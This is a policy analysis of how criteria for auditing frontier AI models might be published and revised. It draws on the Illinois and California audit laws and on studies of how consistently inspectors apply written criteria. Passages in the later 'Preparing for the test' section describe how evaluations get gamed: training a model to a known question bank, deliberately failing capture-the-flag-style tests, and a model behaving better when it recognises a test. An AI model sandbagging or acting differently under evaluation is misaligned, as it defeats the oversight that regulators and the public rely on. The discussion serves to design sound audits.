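The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She expected a registry without clear standards to encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. A company might also advertise a poor audit as if the state had approved it, although the law requires a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

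Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is concerned that companies assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Published criteria could make this worse. If a state listed five tests, companies might stop running a sixth that their own staff considered more revealing.

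The Chamber complains that standards are missing, but waiting will not by itself produce them. In 2024 Anthropic argued that it was not obvious what standards would suit AI systems, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime and gather evidence. This argument supports starting with provisional criteria, as long as someone records the results and revises the criteria.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June 2026, calling for compulsory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In the passages that the California committee quotes, he argues that the risks are now "clearly here" and does not claim that evaluation methods have matured. He could be right about the urgency even if the available tests are poor, but an official blocking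 a release would then need to know how often those tests are wrong.

Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the field would have roughly a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. If nobody publishes criteria by then, each audit firm will make the seven choices separately, and outsiders may learn of them only from a redacted report.

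Some provisional criteria would do less damage than others if they proved wrong. If Illinois told auditors to check 60 approvals and that proved too few, they could check 100 the next year. But if it allowed models to score up to 50% on a cyber test and the danger began at 30%, companies could release dangerous models with an auditor's approval.

Illinois could test the less risky criteria in 2027. California's June draft would have let its commission run voluntary pilots to find out whether its standards worked. Illinois could ask a willing developer to give two auditors the same records, and have the auditors make the seven choices separately before comparing their answers.

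## What the cases show about consistency, gaming and revision

None of the publishers in the eight cases appears to have given several evaluators the same evidence and compared their findings, as Illinois could do in 2027. The last column of this table therefore contains very little:

| Publisher and document | System class | Legal force | Kind of criterion | Route for departures | Method of revision | Evidence of effect |
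|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Standard Review Plan | Large light-water reactors | Optional, but applicants must compare their plant with it | Detailed, from solutions the staff accepted before | Identify and justify every difference | Section by section, with a full update every ten years | Long use, but no measurement |
| FDA, guidance on detection software | Programs that mark possible abnormalities on scans | Optional, beside binding special controls | Study methods, without minimum scores | Use another method that satisfies the law | Occasional revisions and cover notes | Faster approvals after guidance on nine high-risk device types |
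| NAIC, AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Insurers' AI systems | Optional for states | Questions, without acceptance criteria | Examiners may change or omit questions | New versions after comments | A 12-state pilot, without measurements |
| TC260, generative AI standard | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | Recommended, but supports a compulsory filing | Numerical pass marks | Under the 2024 text, explain an equally good measure, though the provision still counts as unmet | New editions, on no known schedule | Counts of completed filings |
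| EU AI Office, Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | Broad terms such as "appropriate", with some exact deadlines | Show compliance in another way | Review at least every two years | No completed evaluation by early December 2026 |
| GovAI and AISI researchers, cyber template | Frontier models said to be unable to enable serious cyberattacks | None | A structure for the argument, without thresholds | Developers need not use it | None set | Disagreements came to light during feedback |
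| OpenAI and Anthropic, safety policies | Their own frontier models | Mainly self-imposed | Capability levels, and arguments that executives judge | Anthropic discloses departures, and OpenAI's management may overrule its advisers | Whenever the company decides | METR found weak support for one conclusion |
| Illinois and California, audit laws | Frontier developers in Illinois, auditors in California | Binding | Mostly the auditor's choice | Illinois developers may change their framework if they publish a reason | Yearly recommendations in Illinois from 2029 | None, because the Illinois audits start in 2028 |

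The only measured effect is Stern's, and she measured how fast the FDA approved devices, not how often its reviewers agreed.

A procedure for departing from review criteria matters only if the criteria are definite. A reactor company can list where its design differs from the NRC's criteria, but an AI developer can hardly show whether it has departed from a criterion as vague as "appropriate". Vague criteria let developers choose their methods, but evaluators can reject those methods just as freely.

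### Agreement and correct findings

The best measurements of how officials apply written criteria come from restaurant inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and King County, Washington. Half of the department's food safety inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review, while the others worked as before. According to an essay by Ho, these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns conducting the inspection, but each scored the violations separately.

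The pairs of inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. Ho and Elias (2019) explain in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that even when inspectors agreed about the risks to food, they cited major items of the health code differently. They could differ over which rule a danger broke, or whether it broke one.

Ho also compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors detected by 17–19%. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Ho and Elias say substantial differences remained.

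The trial is good evidence that comparing judgements makes officials more consistent. It is weaker evidence that their findings became more accurate, because nobody had a list of the true violations to check against. The extra citations probably mean that lenient inspectors were overlooking fewer violations. But agreement would also have risen if peer review had made every inspector too strict.

Nuclear regulation is also inconsistent, despite its written requirements. In the same article, Ho cites a study of 40 NRC inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. An audit attributed the potential for inconsistency to subjective criteria combined with "considerable staff discretion". These inspectors check operating plants, so the figures don't measure how consistently reviewers apply the Standard Review Plan.

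Evaluators can increase agreement by examining less. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) draws on interviews with people who certify software, some of them under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. It reports that evaluators sometimes avoided reviewing source code, partly to make results more consistent between evaluators. One interviewee warned that without design evidence, the argument for a product that protects information can look the same as the argument for one that doesn't. Two laboratories could then reach the same conclusions about both products and be wrong about one of them.

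Greater agreement does not always reduce accuracy in this way. Evaluators of aviation software were comfortable using source code because they could check some of its properties objectively, such as how much of the code the tests had exercised. A publisher should therefore look for evidence that is objective and directly related to the danger, and be suspicious if agreement improves only after evaluators stop looking at something difficult.

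Reviewers of safety cases face a similar temptation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating part of such reviews, warns that manual reviewers may review cases superficially, focusing on presentation instead of the argument. Two reviewers who checked only that every claim had a box in the diagram would probably agree with each other, whether or not the argument was sound.

Nobody appears to have published a study designed to measure how often reviewers of the same safety case agree. The closest evidence is in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of whom separately looked for faulty reasoning in three safety cases. In a case about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four of the 29 different fallacies were found by both. In a case about storing radioactive waste, one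 reviewer found three and the other none, although both considered it the most convincing of the three cases.

These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it was. Most of the fallacies in the aircraft case were repetitions of one inference, which one reviewer marked every time and the other stopped marking after the first few. But the reviewers also marked different passages as ambiguous, which a shared rule about repetitions would not have fixed. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to test consistency.

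Comparing two reviewers' lists of flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose two people review an AI safety case separately, each finds ten flaws, and five are the same. Each has found half of the other's flaws, so each has perhaps found half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20, of which they have found 15. If only two were the same, the total would be about 50, with 32 still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers search independently. If both miss the subtle flaws, the true total is higher.

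The same person's judgement of an argument can also vary. In *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, students judged the conclusions of short arguments on a four-step scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and later repeated some of the judgements. Their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 0.9 of a step. Professional reviewers may be more consistent, but two people can hardly agree with each other more closely than each agrees with their own earlier judgements.

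### Why written criteria may need training and decisions beside them

In 2005 the same county's health department accidentally tested a written checklist without training when it revised its code. It put about half of the violations on the checklist, while inspectors still had to recall the others. According to a Cato Institute brief, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) compared 15 violations whose wording had not changed, using 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors. The checklist had no appreciable effect on what the inspectors cited.

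Some written criteria may still be useful despite this result. The checklist reminded inspectors of existing rules without explaining them better, and the researchers measured how often inspectors cited violations, not how often two inspectors agreed. But the result is a reason not to expect much from a list of subjects alone, such as the exhibits for insurance examiners.

The inspectors disagreed about how to judge risk and apply the rules to particular kitchens, even though the federal model for their code runs to nearly 800 pages. As part of peer review, they met weekly to discuss photographs from the field and work out how to use their discretion. The department also wrote new standards for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently. An AI regulator could likewise start with paired reviews and write its most detailed criteria where the reviewers disagreed.

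Inspectors also picked up habits that are hard to write into a code. One veteran used to ask deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be dirty inside. The year before, one such slicer had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Reading the transcripts behind a reassuringly low score would be a similar habit for an AI evaluator.

Discussion can make reviewers more consistent even without months of training. Kitchenham, Sjoberg and colleagues (2010) asked eight reviewers to judge four software engineering papers with a nine-question checklist. The reviewers agreed poorly when they worked alone, and much better after discussing the papers. Two pairs who talked were more reliable than eight reviewers working alone. Some of that agreement may come from reviewers deferring to a confident colleague, which is why the specimen review plan has reviewers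 record their doubts before the discussion.

Calibrating reviewers on shared examples has limits too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented mental health messages, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric with eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all differences in the scores come from the answers rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

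The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong finding could matter most. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the differences had a consistent direction. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture, so more practice with the rubric would probably not have reconciled them. Three people are too few to represent psychiatrists in general, and they judged isolated answers without knowing the patient.

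A publisher could settle such a dispute by choosing one approach, such as requiring every answer to a suicidal user to include a crisis line. Evaluators would then agree more often, but their agreement would not show that the criterion is right. A psychiatrist who thinks an abrupt referral drives people away would still consider it wrong.

Published decisions help with the narrower problem of how a criterion applies to particular facts. In 2010 a New York inspector cited a bar for a cocktail made with raw egg white, although the menu carried a warning, and the department overruled the citation after an outcry. In Seattle, two inspectors disagreed about the raw eggs in one restaurant's Caesar dressing. A published ruling with reasons could settle such a question for every later inspector. An AI regulator would need to publish refusals as well as approvals, because approvals alone do not show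 where the limit is. It would also have to mark decisions that relied on a test it no longer trusts, or evaluators might keep copying them.

A regulator could check whether these measures work by having two teams each do some of the same reviews separately. If the teams agreed in 12 of 20 reviews, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and few regulators will review even 20 frontier models a year. It would be better to compare the findings topic by topic. Five duplicated reviews with ten topics each would give 50 comparisons, although topics within one review are not fully independent.

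### Preparing for the test

Design rules once dominated safety regulation in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question these rules, partly because the rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems comprehensively. Published guidance for AI could have the same fault if developers prepare only for what it covers.

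Publishers often want developers to prepare for a review. If a developer learns that evaluators will test for privacy violations and fixes its model's privacy problems, the guidance has worked. Preparation becomes a problem when it raises the model's score more than it improves the model.

China's 2025 standard makes it easy to train a chatbot to the test, because a provider may write its own test questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 84% of new questions safely, and the provider trains it on the 2,000 questions in its bank until it answers 99% of those safely. It will pass the 90% mark on any sample from the bank but still answer only about 84% of other questions safely. The monthly update to the bank might not expose this. If the provider replaced 10% of the questions, the score would fall only to 97.5%, and it would have to replace more than 60% before the chatbot could be expected to fail.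 No public evidence shows how many providers do this, but an official could detect it by asking 1,000 questions the provider had never seen.

Publication can also change how reviewers behave. King County later began posting restaurant grades, and it sent independent contractors to observe food handling without reporting to the owners. After 18 months, Ho and Elias found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or risky practices. The county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations, but the contractors did not observe a matching fall. Apparently the inspectors had become more lenient once a citation could lower a restaurant's grade. An Illinois auditor might feel similar pressure, because the audit summary will become public and the client can hire someone else next year.

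The usual reply to worries about gaming is to publish the criteria but keep the test items secret, as in a school exam with a published syllabus. Developers would know the subject, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and could practise on sample questions, but they would not know which questions the evaluator will ask. This would be a clear improvement in the case of the Chinese chatbot, because memorising a bank of questions would no longer help.

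Keeping the test questions secret is hard, though, because an evaluator who runs the test on the developer's servers may leave a record of every question there. If each review had a 5% chance of leaking the questions, the chance of at least one leak in 20 reviews would be about 64%. The European Commission can reduce this risk by making a company switch off logging, but an evaluator without that power needs its own servers or a steady supply of new questions.

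A developer can also prepare for a type of question without seeing the questions. It might train a model to refuse anything that resembles a capture-the-flag exercise. The model would then do badly on every secret exercise but remain useful to a real attacker. To catch this, the evaluator could test a version of the model that does not refuse and vary the form of the tasks. Keeping the questions secret also does not help if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

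Secret items also make it harder for the public to check the evaluator. A developer that fails cannot point out that a question was ambiguous or its answer key wrong, and outsiders cannot judge whether the test measures anything important. Evaluators can reduce these problems by having an independent expert inspect the items beforehand and by publishing retired items. An evaluator that published 100 of its 300 items each year would have to write 100 replacements, which is expensive if each is a realistic cyberattack.

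Much of the evidence in a review, including the argument of a safety case, does not consist of answers to test items. The evaluator can still keep secret which parts of this evidence it will check. An Illinois auditor could announce that it will check 60 of the company's 200 approvals without saying which ones, and an evaluator of a safety case could do the same with transcripts. A random selection is safer than a secret bank of test items because the evaluator can draw a new selection each time. Random checks will catch a company that keeps good records only where it expects someone to look, but they won't catch a promise that was too weak from the start.

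The reply is therefore right about memorisation, as long as the evaluator writes and runs the test. But evaluators still need to change the kinds of test as well as the items.

### Ways to keep guidance current

Every way of revising guidance makes some things predictable for developers and leaves others open:

| Method | What a developer can predict | What it cannot predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
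| Fixed review date | When the criteria may change | How they will change | The criteria may be wrong long before the date |
| Revision trigger | Which event will reopen the criteria | When the event will happen | Somebody has to notice the event and accept that it counts |
| Interim list of new issues | Which new questions evaluators will ask | Which answers will satisfy them | Evaluators have no criteria for the new issues |
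| Stable principles with replaceable annexes | The form of the argument | The tests and pass marks | The annex may decide the result |
| Expiry date | How long the present criteria will last | What will replace them, and whether anything will | The publisher may let useful criteria lapse |

Fixed review dates help developers plan long projects. They work less well for frontier AI, because a two-year review could come ten months late if capabilities keep growing at AISI's faster estimated rate. With fixed dates, a publisher may also put off fixing a known fault until the next review.

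Triggers can respond sooner, and some reduce predictability only a little. If a publisher promises to replace a test once the best models complete 90% of its hardest tasks, developers can see the change coming by watching the scores. A trigger such as "a material improvement in evaluation methods" gives them less warning. Developers can also game a trigger. For example, a developer whose unreleased model has passed the 90% mark could delay the change by withholding the score. To prevent this, the publisher would need a right to see such results.

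An interim list, like the one in the NRC's 1996 draft, is quicker to write than new criteria. For AI, a publisher might add a new jailbreak to the list in March. A developer under review in April would know that it had to address the jailbreak, but one evaluator might accept a filter while another might want the model retrained. Relying on a list therefore makes reviews somewhat less consistent, and the inconsistency grows the longer an issue stays on it.

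Replaceable annexes can offer less stability than they seem to. A developer may know that it must compare its model with human apprentices, but it can't tell whether the model will pass unless it also knows what score the model must stay below. A notice period would help, perhaps 90 days for a change that makes a test more precise and no notice for a change that replaces a leaked test.

None of the eight publishers appears to have put an expiry date on its criteria, although DeepMind limited how long its safety case would cover successor models. Criteria with an expiry date lapse unless the publisher renews them, whereas criteria with only a review date stay in force even if the publisher misses it. An expiry date is useful for a single test that is likely to stop working. For a whole document, it could be worse than a late revision, since evaluators would have to go back to judging without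 criteria.

Some reviews will be under way when the guidance changes. Suppose a developer submits its evidence in June, the publisher replaces one of the tests in July, and the evaluator is due to decide in September. If the evaluator keeps using the old criteria, the developer can rely on its preparations, but the evaluator may have to approve a model because it passed a test that no longer works. If the evaluator switches to the new criteria immediately, the developer may have to start again, and a publisher could delay an unwelcome model by repeatedly revising the guidance.

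The evaluator can decide when to apply a change by looking at the reason for it. A new report format, a different order of topics or a more convenient test can wait for the next review, much as the NRC lets applicants use the version in force six months before docketing. If the old test is found to miss a serious danger, the change should apply immediately, but only to the finding that relied on that test. In the example, the evaluator would ask for new evidence on that point and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The final report should state which version the evaluator used and any exceptions. Otherwise, two models approved in the same month may look comparable when they are not.

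Some approvals will also rest on a test that later proves unreliable. The evaluator can state in each approval which findings depend on which test, so that it knows which findings to reopen.

### When guidance for a class is premature

A publisher that has reviewed few systems of a type doesn't yet know which problems recur. The NRC's record of accepted solutions helps only when the same safety issues arise again. Criteria drawn from the one outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, for example, would reflect the peculiarities of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the six reviewers. A publisher that has reviewed only one system also can't estimate how often its criteria would reject a safe system or accept a dangerous one.

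Disputed methods are a second reason to hold back. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the methodology for frontier AI safety cases was at an early stage, and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If a publisher endorses an unproven method, evaluators who agree will appear to know more than they do. Critics have already said that safety cases in other industries can give a false sense of assurance. However, a dispute justifies holding back only on the criterion it concerns. Experts who disagree about how to detect a hidden ability can still agree that the developer should state which tools it gave the model.

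The third sign is that systems in the class keep leaving it or changing what they do. A medical chatbot may drift from explaining a prescription to recommending a dose, and a model that qualified for the inability template in 2024 may have a successor that depends on safeguards. Criteria for such a class may be sound and still apply to the wrong systems. Before writing any criteria, a publisher can test the class's boundary with little effort by giving two evaluators descriptions of 20 real products and asking which ones belong. If they disagree about five, a quarter of developers would not know which guidance to follow, and better acceptance criteria would not help them.
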